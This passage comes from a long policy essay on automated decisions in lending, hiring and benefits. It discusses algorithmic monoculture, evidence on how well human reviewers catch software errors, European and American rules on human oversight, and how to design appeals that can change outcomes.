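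The CFPB has also loosened its fair lending rules. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the agency then withdrew a 2020 guide for lenders that wanted to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities. The CFPB cannot abolish the duty to give reasons by changing its own rules, because that duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### How a shared score removes exit

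Borrowers would have less need of explanations if they could simply go to another lender. Suppose there are five lenders, and each wrongly refuses 30% of good applicants, meaning people who would repay. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the share of good applicants whom all five refuse is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

If all five lenders use the same score and the same threshold, they refuse the same people, so 30% of good applicants are refused by all five. Out of 10,000 good applicants, 3,000 cannot get a loan, instead of 24. An inspector who tested only one lender would find the same error rate in both cases and might miss the difference.

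Lenders that use different formulas can still wrongly refuse the same people if the formulas rely on the same false data. Suppose false entries lead all five lenders to refuse the same 20% of good applicants, and each lender independently refuses one in eight of the others. Each lender then wrongly refuses 30% of good applicants in total, and just over 20% cannot get a loan from any of the five.

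When lenders share a credit score, a borrower refused by one loses the bargaining power that comes from being able to go to another. If five lenders make independent mistakes, a good applicant refused by one has a 99% chance of getting a loan from at least one of the other four. If they use the same score, the other four will refuse her too, and she may have to go to a lender that specialises in people with low scores. If it charges 25% on a loan of 10,000 and the others would have charged 10%, she pays an extra 1,500 in interest in the first year. If the specialist has no competitors, it has little reason to offer her 12%, even if it realises that she is a safe borrower.

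A shared credit score could strengthen the position of borrowers it favours while leaving the others with no choice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if all firms rank job candidates in the same way, the successful ones receive several offers and may be able to bargain for higher pay. Someone with an excellent credit score can likewise use one lender's offer to seek better terms from another.

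The shared record also makes a successful challenge more valuable. Once the applicant gets the false missed payment removed from that record, all five lenders will see the correction. If she instead persuades one bank to make an exception, the other four will still refuse her.

### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone grows the same crop. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), it happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

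In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms' use of the same algorithm can do damage even if nothing goes wrong with it. In their model, two firms each choose whether to rank candidates with their own method or with a more accurate shared one. Each firm may do better with the shared method, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they make the same mistakes, so neither will spot a good candidate the other has overlooked. Their hires can then be worse on average than if each firm had used its own, less accurate method.

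*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced a way to measure how often every system fails the same people. It divides the share of people this happens to by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. For the five lenders with a shared score, the result is 30% ÷ 0.243%, or about 123. For independent lenders, it would be 1. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that real systems in several fields tend to fail the same people, and that improving the systems mostly did not change this.

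The best evidence about decisions that affect people's livelihoods comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software recommended some of them based on the results. Employers usually rejected the rest. Most employers had their own model, but 12 of the games were the same for everyone, and pymetrics could reuse an applicant's results for 330 days.

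Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended against 10% every time. The figure was 4% among those who applied for ten. On average, it recommended against 41.8% of the applicants for each position. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, only about 3% of applicants would be rejected for all four positions, and about one in 6,000 for all ten. This comparison is rough, but the researchers' test, which used the actual rate for each position, also found far more repeated rejections than chance would produce.

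They also had pymetrics test a random sample of applicants against 495 models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results would have received at least 52 recommendations, but people cannot apply for every job. In a simulation where they applied for a realistic range of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk that all would be rejected below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

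Some people would be rejected repeatedly even if employers didn't share a supplier, because they are weaker candidates for almost any job. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by comparing their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally attractive, so weak candidates could not have caused repeated rejections. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the real applicants' repeated rejections were caused by the shared software.

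How far these results apply to credit is also uncertain. Like the stored game results, a credit file follows a person from one application to the next. But lenders can add their own data, and a missed payment is probably better evidence of whether someone will repay a loan than a game is of how well they would do a job.

Shared scores can also create unfairness between groups that no single lender would notice. In an example from *Fairness under Competition* (2025), two lenders use the same outside system to assess one group of borrowers. If they use separate, independent systems for another group, and every system approves 70% of good applicants, each lender treats both groups equally. Yet 91% of good applicants in the second group can get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 70% in the first.

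### Does a monoculture exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that calculations like the one with five lenders are misleading. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that helped to start the debate. The calculation assumes that each lender keeps the same threshold however many people pass it. Under that assumption, independent lenders make more loans in total, so fewer people go without. But if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates will end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They think lending is roughly similar, because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

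If the five lenders had money for only 7,000 loans, at least 3,000 of the 10,000 good applicants would go without one under either system, so the figure of 0.24% would be too low. But the supply of loans is less fixed than the supply of jobs, because a bank that finds more people who are likely to repay can often raise more money to lend to them. The real difference between the two systems is probably smaller than the example suggests, but larger than zero.

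Independent mistakes also have a drawback that the example leaves out. Suppose each lender correctly refuses 70% of the people who would not repay. With a shared score, 30% of these people will find at least one lender that approves them, but if the lenders decide independently, 83% will. The lenders would then have to cover the extra losses, probably by charging everyone more, and some of those borrowers would have debts they could not pay.

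Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, since any decent algorithm responds when people's circumstances change. This is less reassuring for a borrower whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment. American credit bureaus can generally report a missed payment for seven years, and paying her own bills on time will not remove the false entry.

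Competition may limit the damage, because a lender with better information can profit from good borrowers whom other lenders reject because of the shared score. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the harm from firms using the same algorithm in one model of hiring, and concludes that this monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare can be high even if a small group is always excluded, and that group has the weakest bargaining position.

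### What scoring replaced

Defenders of credit scores argue that the earlier system was worse. Before scoring, a bank manager could refuse an applicant because of their accent, family or race, and might give no reason. A score applies the same rule to everyone, and researchers can check it against whether borrowers later repay.

Scoring also made it cheaper to assess people, which can make small loans worth offering to people a bank would otherwise have ignored. The same kind of saving made small debts worth pursuing under Robodebt and small claims worth refusing at Cigna.

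A shared record can also make it easier for a borrower to leave her lender. Without one, only her own bank knows that she has always paid on time, so it can charge her more than a rival with the same information would. A credit score lets her take her reputation to other lenders. In this respect, borrowers with good records depend less on any one provider than Uber drivers, who cannot take their ratings with them.

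These are good reasons to keep credit scoring, but none of them requires scores to be hard to challenge. Borrowers benefit from a shared record only if it is accurate, and the scores themselves could be better. *Credit Scores* found that 21% of Americans in its data had a subprime score, and that 22% of this group defaulted at rates typical of the next category up. So nearly 5% of the population looked riskier than they were. Another 15% of the subprime group belonged in the riskier category below. The paper's own model predicted default rates to within five percentage points in every risk category, which suggests that lenders could judge people more accurately without returning to decisions by bank managers.

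Credit scoring works less well for people who have never borrowed. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, quotes someone who had developed risk models abroad and pointed out that having no credit history doesn't make a person a bad borrower. Staff at some Kenyan lenders consider local customs when they interpret scores, and sometimes override the scores. Fast-growing digital lenders, which make many small loans, leave more of the decision to software. A manager who can override a score may help a first-time borrower who was scored unfairly, but may also favour friends.

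## Human review of automated decisions: legal rights and measured effects

Many laws now prescribe human review as the remedy for automated decisions. A person examines the result before or after it takes effect, as when staff at a Kenyan lender overrule a credit score. The reviewer can listen to a borrower and make an exception, but can also approve whatever the software recommends. Automatic approval leaves the borrower no better off and makes the decision look more careful than it was.

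### What makes a review meaningful

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European standard to guidelines from 2017, in which the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than a token. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test to employers that use recruitment software. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. Guidance of this kind comes down to four requirements:

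1. The reviewer can see the full record, including the data behind the score and anything the user has sent in.
2. The reviewer is competent, which means knowing both the subject and the ways the software tends to go wrong.
3. The reviewer has enough time to read the record and think about it.
4. The reviewer has the authority to decide differently.

Suppose a bank refuses a borrower a loan because her file includes someone else's missed phone payment. An employee who sees only that she scored 85 and needed 100 will confirm the refusal. To check whether the missed payment is hers, the employee needs to see the record of it and the borrower's letter saying that she was never a customer of that phone company.

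Time is the easiest requirement to measure. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. Reading 600 words at 250 words a minute would take all of that time and leave none for thinking about the case. A 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read, so one person could handle at most 40 a day, and the provider would need five reviewers instead of one. ProPublica reported a much shorter review time for Cigna's PxDx system, 1.2 seconds per claim.

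Employees who are allowed to overrule the software may still not do so. Most will learn to agree with it if they have to write a justification every time they disagree but never when they agree.

### From error to correction

A wrong decision has to get through three stages before a reviewer can put it right:

share of errors corrected = chance that someone reviews the case × chance that the reviewer spots the error × chance that the reviewer may change the result

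Review corrects nothing if any of the three is zero. Under Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, an assessor meets every older person and may well notice that the funding level is too low. But the assessor has no power to raise it.

Suppose a lender's employee looks at every refusal, spots 20% of the mistakes in the 144 seconds available, and has the authority to overturn the refusal in 90% of those cases. The employee can then correct 18% of the mistakes (0.2 × 0.9). Full authority would raise that only to 20%, while enough time to spot twice as many mistakes would raise it to 36%.

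When review happens only on request, the share of errors it corrects depends first on how many wrongly treated people ask for it. Medicare Advantage patients appeal 11.5% of refusals. If patients with wrongful refusals appeal at the same rate as everyone else, even a perfect reviewer would correct only 11.5% of the errors.

The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers can introduce. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40 of them but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right ones, the number of errors rises from 100 to 105. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. This matters less to a borrower whose loan the lender has refused, because a reviewer who looks only at refusals cannot make her position worse. The lender loses money when reviewers approve people who then default, so it has a reason to restrict overrides.

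The same formula gives a rough idea of how much bargaining power a review can restore. In the earlier example of splitting a surplus, an account closure with a fraud marker cut what a driver could earn elsewhere from 400 to 100 a week, and the driver's share of the joint earnings from 650 to 500. Suppose the closure would be a mistake and a review removes the marker 18% of the time. The driver could then expect to earn 0.18 × 400 + 0.82 × 100 = 154 elsewhere, and the driver's share would be (1,000 + 154 − 100) ÷ 2 = 527. The review restores 27 of the lost 150. A review that corrected 80% of mistakes would restore 120, if drivers knew about it and believed it worked.

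### How often reviewers spot mistakes

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would notice that software was discriminating. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions using recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow both systems' recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

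The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025), and it did not reduce bias about nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it, whichever system gave the advice.

Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, so it would be wrong to conclude that these professionals were careless. If software recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women, a reviewer who opens one rejected woman's file finds a decent candidate who narrowly missed out, as 40 of the men also did. Only a count across all 200 files reveals the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in when something looks unusual, and one "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives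 and checks its overall results. Only the last job includes the count that would expose the discrimination.

The software also affects how many mistakes people catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) examined cases in which software wrongly matches photos of two different people. Reviewers' success at catching these matches varied with the algorithm and its security settings, and algorithms of similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well they worked with human reviewers. This may be because some algorithms rely on the same facial features as reviewers do. If both rely on the shape of the eyes, a stranger with similar eyes will fool both.

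A buyer who looks only at accuracy would miss this difference. If two systems each produce ten false matches, and reviewers catch eight from the first but three from the second, the second leaves seven mistakes uncorrected and the first leaves two. The study suggests considering this difference when choosing an algorithm, and testing reviewers on the kinds of mistakes their software makes.

Small details of a reviewer's task can also affect how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring people to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong, rather than only mark them, made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A provider may therefore be able to keep overrides low without forbidding them, just by adding a form to fill in. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than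 enthusiasts did.

In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova with 292 participants, people could choose to rely on an algorithm's predictions, and some could also adjust those predictions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites the experiment's finding that people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. The option to adjust made people more willing to choose the algorithm but did not improve the decisions.

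All these tests compare decisions with a right answer, but some decisions have none. Nobody can look up whether a university should have admitted a particular applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* proposes testing instead whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose an admissions officer accepts an applicant whose file shows a score of 72, but would have rejected the same file with a score of 68. If the two scores differ only because of chance in how the model was built, the applicant's admission depended on that chance, even though an officer made the decision.

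### Green's critique and the later evidence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that by promising protection, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and avoid responsibility for it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, and then produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

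Part of Green's evidence came from an earlier experiment conducted with Yiling Chen. Participants read about criminal defendants and predicted, with or without a risk score, how the defendants would behave if released before trial. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not improve accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that it helped, but that participants still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In both accounts, the score affected black and white defendants differently.

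Later research supports Green's first objection on average, but also shows when it fails. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI typically did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both.

Reviewers have an advantage when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, with help from a risk score. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.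 The workers did not know about the fault, but they could tell from the caller's account and the family's records that the score did not fit.

This is stronger evidence than most laboratory work, because the workers were doing their normal jobs and the mistakes were real. But the fault was in the software's inputs, which a person can check against the facts. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study faced a biased pattern and had no comparable record to check it against.

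Research on judges is mixed. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, followed them 70% of the time. In a randomised trial of that tool, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that its recommendations did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse.

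*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that when judges overrode an algorithm, about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. *Man and machine* explains that the successful judges made good use of information the algorithm did not have, whereas the same kind of information did not explain the other judges' decisions. The value of a judge's discretion to a defendant therefore depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

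Overrides can also bring back the prejudices that software was supposed to remove. In *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from a sentencing algorithm. Black defendants received longer sentences. These findings are a good reason to record overrides and check them for patterns. The records would also show whether a few judges consistently improve on the software.

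One response is to save reviewers' time for the cases where they can help most. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, argues that human judgement is indispensable above all in ambiguous cases. If a lender sends only borderline scores to its staff, they can spend 12 minutes on each instead of 144 seconds. But software also makes mistakes in cases that don't look borderline. Three missed payments recorded in error would put a good borrower far below the threshold, and staff who reviewed only borderline scores would never see her file, so she needs a way to request a review herself.

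### What even a good reviewer cannot do

The accuracy studies don't measure one benefit of review, which is that someone listens to the person affected. *Better together*, which examines the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of discrimination. An older person may want someone to hear about her life at home even if her funding level stays the same. Being heard can make a refusal easier to accept, but it doesn't increase her bargaining power. In Emerson's terms, it may only make her dependence less uncomfortable.

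The timing of human review makes a bigger difference to a user's position. Review before an Uber driver is suspended would protect income that a later review could not restore.

The reviewer usually works for the provider, which can replace the reviewer, change the instructions or increase the workload. Even a fair reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for a tribunal. Checking decisions for errors also cannot undo a shift in power that did not involve errors. For example, a person who checked each of Uber's dynamic fares against the company's formula would have found nothing to correct.

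### Reviewers in name only

A nominal reviewer can end up taking the blame for a system's errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the person nearest to an accident in a badly designed system protects the system and its makers by taking the blame. If an employee with 144 seconds per case signs a wrongful refusal, the provider can describe it as that employee's lapse.

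*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for real control that would prevent this. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The overloaded employee meets neither condition. The manager who set the quota of 200 cases probably comes closer, and would be a better person to question.

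For the user, the legal effect can be worse than the misplaced blame. If a court accepts that a person made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the user loses the right to demand human intervention because it is considered to have already happened. The provider could therefore save money by adding a cursory human review. Reviewing 100,000 refusals a year takes about 280 hours of staff time at ten seconds each, and 20,000 hours at 12 minutes each.

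The Amsterdam and SCHUFA rulings have made it harder for providers to avoid legal limits on automated decisions by claiming that a human was involved. But someone has to bring a case first, and people who receive a letter mentioning a "specialist team" have little reason to suspect that nobody read their file.

Override statistics don't settle the question either, because a reviewer who changes 1% of decisions may be inattentive, or the software may be right 99% of the time. Planted errors would give a clearer answer. If an inspector adds 100 cases with known mistakes to the review queue and the provider corrects 18, the result measures the last two parts of the formula together. Adding the cases before the provider chooses which ones to review would measure all three.

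### The law in Europe and the United States

Five sets of rules differ mainly in what happens when software and a person both contribute to a decision.

| | Applies from | Decisions covered | What the user can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
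| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018; changes under negotiation | Significant decisions by software alone | Human intervention, a chance to respond, a way to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for most uses affecting individuals | High-risk systems, whoever makes the final decision | Nothing directly; the duty falls on companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Significant decisions based on high-risk systems | An explanation |
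| California's privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions in which software replaces, or largely replaces, a person | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a court case delays it | Consequential decisions that software materially influences | Notice, correction of data, human review in some cases |

The UK used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions. It now generally allows them, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender, for example, no longer needs a justification to leave refusals to software, and the borrower has to object.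 This moves effort from the provider to the user, and the low appeal rates in American health insurance suggest that many people will never use their right to challenge a decision.

The new British law is stronger in one respect. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so an employer cannot escape the safeguards by having someone click a button. Enforcement is its weak point. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports on the ICO's contacts with more than 30 employers, which often relied solely on recruitment software without effective oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also notes that organisations apply the meaningful involvement standard inconsistently. The Act lets ministers decide by regulation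 which kinds of involvement count, so the standard could become looser or tighter without a new Act.

The EU is debating a smaller change in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

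EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that this replaces a prohibition with a permission. The EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle, as Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports. In a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, kept the right but accepted the second change in an explanatory passage. These passages are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

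That second change could matter a great deal to people like Ault, whose social media account Meta closed. Under the draft, a company relying on the contract exception would no longer have to explain why an employee could not have checked the case first. The user could still demand human intervention afterwards. The change would not affect the Platform Work Directive's separate ban on automated suspensions of drivers and couriers.

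EU member states settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the wording may still change (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, duties still apply when a person joins the process. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, managing workers, deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, and pricing life and health insurance, but not banning someone from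 a social network.

For face recognition in public places, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the second person catches far fewer additional false matches.

Green had asked for evidence that the overseers catch mistakes, but Article 14 does not require it. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the Act that moved the rules for these high-risk uses, including Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2027 (*AI Act*, 2026).

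Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not a right to a new decision. It applies even if an employee made the final choice, so it would reach many decisions that fall outside Article 22. Its start date is still 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also delayed. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

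California's rules come closest to making the four requirements law. Human involvement exempts a decision from the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not set a minimum time for this review. A business that uses software in place of people must normally let consumers opt out, but it can choose instead to offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

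Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) dates the new law to 14 May 2026 and notes that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, the new law defines the technology broadly, including software whose scores or rankings people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. An employer that ranks applicants by software and has a manager choose from the top ten could therefore have duties in Colorado, even if the manager's involvement put the employer outside California's rules.

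The protection is narrower than the definition suggests. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software, and that people can obtain human review only in some cases. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. If a company refuses a review the law requires, the person it turned down can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue the company under this law.

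## Designing an appeal that can change the outcome

A right to human review does little for someone who never hears of it or who runs out of money before the reviewer replies. Providers or lawmakers can correct many more mistakes by designing the appeal better, even with the same software and reviewers.

### From a right to a design

In 2019, Almada argued that people should be able to challenge a system while its makers are still building it, as well as after it has decided their case, and called this contestability by design (cited in Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, *Contestable AI by Design*, 2022). If welfare claimants had seen Robodebt's averaging formula in advance, for example, they could have pointed out that students rarely earn the same amount all year.

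Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on the Australian government's proposed principles for ethical AI, written in 2019 while Robodebt was still running. Most of the organisations wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Many also wanted the law to enforce the principles, which were voluntary.

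Alfrink and colleagues then reviewed the research and sorted its recommendations into five features of a system and six practices for building and running one. One feature is a set of built-in safeguards. For example, a second system, run by someone outside the organisation, could check each decision and send disagreements to a person, which could catch mistakes that nobody had appealed.

European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but includes little detail on how an appeal should work. American proposals have mostly favoured audits and risk assessments over individual challenges.

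### Where challenges fail

Stewart matches each of the five points at which a challenge can fail with a remedy.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender refuses a loan without giving a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The reason is "insufficient credit history", which the borrower cannot check | A right to inspect and test the decision |
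| Evidence without a forum | A platform shows when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A compulsory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and past rulings |
| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on the record | A duty to correct |

A challenge has to get past all five obstacles. If half of the people with good cases who reached each obstacle got past it, about 3% would get their decision corrected (0.5⁵). Perfect explanations would remove the first obstacle, but would raise the figure only to about 6%.

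Stewart's court cases also suggest that explanations achieve little by themselves. Claimants with access to evidence won 94% of resolved cases whether the provider had explained its decision in detail or not at all. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost, though that is too few cases to prove much.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan, and she learns from an explanation that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score, even though larger loans are usually harder to repay. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, such an oddity need not affect her own score, and even an error in her score may not matter. If the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment, and the software estimates hers at 45% when the true figure is 50%, the lender would still refuse her after correcting the error.

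They instead recommend evidence about the applicant's own case. The simplest kind is evidence that her file contains an error. She has to show what the correct information is and that it would have changed the decision, so they want lenders to let her rerun the software with the corrected details.

New facts can also overturn a decision when everything on file is correct. A student flagged by software for cheating can produce handwritten notes or earlier drafts that the software did not take into account. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend that American government agencies accept such evidence. If the law promises medically necessary treatment, patients must be able to prove necessity with facts the software does not use.

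The third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, and different choices can lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose a lender could have used any of ten equally accurate models, six of which would reject the woman's application and four of which would approve it. Either the six or the four are wrong about her, so a lender that picked a model at random had at least a 40% chance of picking one that was wrong. This is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to give her the loan, since most of the models would reject her.

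Huang and Grote say an appeal can lead to a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure, as well as a reversal. The disagreement among models might get the woman a fresh decision from a loan officer, and proof that a debt belongs to someone else should get it removed from her file.

### Notice and reasons

Landau and colleagues want agencies to tell the public about a system before adopting it, so that people can object to its faults before it affects thousands of cases. They also want agencies to tell each person that software helped decide their case, and what that person would have to show to contest the decision.

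Providers can easily leave out what evidence a claimant needs to win an appeal. A provider that writes "your income does not match our records" has given a reason, but the claimant also needs a line such as "send us your payslips for 3 to 16 May" to know how to win.

### Access to evidence and the burden of proof

People can test a decision only if the provider can repeat it. If a lender has updated its software and kept no copy of the old version, neither side can find out how that version calculated the borrower's score. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records of every version, so that the same information still produces the same result when someone challenges a decision.

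Stewart would let anyone turned down by software ask, within 30 days, for access to the version that made the decision and test up to 50 changes to their own application. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might say that it wants people with recent training, and an independent adjudicator would decide whether that reason was good enough.

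Maria would see scores but not the program, so most of the employer's trade secrets would stay protected. But a dishonest employer could write software that recognises test applications and treats them more fairly than real ones. Stewart compares this to cheating in vehicle emissions tests and suggests that regulators send unannounced tests of their own.

Sometimes there is no record to test. Suppose 100 wrongly suspended drivers appeal, and in 40 cases nobody has kept the trip data. All 40 lose if they have to prove their innocence. They win if the company has to prove its accusation, but so do any dishonest drivers whose data is missing. Only the company can prevent this, by keeping the data, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on it. Stewart would require providers to keep their logs for three years and would count missing evidence against the provider.

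### Whether the decision waits for the appeal

A provider can carry out a decision at once or wait until the appeal is over. Waiting protects users who have done nothing wrong, but it lets the others continue their misconduct. Suppose an appeal takes four weeks. An honest driver suspended for that time loses €1,600, and a dishonest one who keeps working costs the company €1,200. If half of the drivers who appeal are honest, suspending them all causes an average loss of €800 per appeal, while letting them all work causes €600. Letting them work is cheaper if more than about 43% of those who appeal are honest.

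This calculation gives a euro the same weight for both sides. A driver with two weeks of savings needs the money far more than the company does, which is a reason to wait even if fewer than 43% are honest. But a company should not let a driver accused of assault keep driving just because the calculation favours waiting.

American courts have applied similar reasoning to public benefits. In 1970 the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could stop someone's welfare payments, but in 1976 it let them stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Landau and colleagues describe the court's test, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost.

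Payment disputes are easier, because a pause endangers nobody. An American who disputes a credit card charge in writing can generally withhold that amount while the card company investigates, so the company gains nothing by delaying. A rule like this tempts some people to dispute charges they owe, but modest interest on those amounts would make that less attractive.

A provider can also suspend only part of a decision. For example, a social media company could stop a banned user from posting but let them download their photos and tell their contacts what happened.

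### Reviewers and deadlines

Some submitters in Lyons and colleagues' study favoured internal review, because the provider is often best placed to reverse its own decision. Others wanted an outside reviewer, who has less reason to defend that decision. An appeals process can offer both, and if rejected appeals go to the outside reviewer automatically, as in Medicare Advantage, the user does not have to file a second one.

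Reviewers often miss errors they have no way to check for, so they need evidence and training as well as independence. Landau and colleagues want the officials and judges who hear appeals to learn how automated systems go wrong. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for a "credible second look", in which reviewers have access to the record and follow published timelines.

Users usually need more time than providers. A short deadline for appealing shuts out people who are ill, away from home or still looking for old documents. Stewart's 30 days for requesting tests seems short next to the six months that social media users in the EU have to complain. A long deadline for the provider lets it benefit from delay.

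The penalty for missing an appeal deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. If a debt is cancelled when an agency fails to answer an appeal in time, the agency has a strong reason to reply. A deadline has little effect if the provider can ignore the result of the appeal, as platforms can with outside dispute bodies. Automatic cancellation would be too risky for bans that protect other people from violence, so a fine for late answers would be safer in those cases.

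### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

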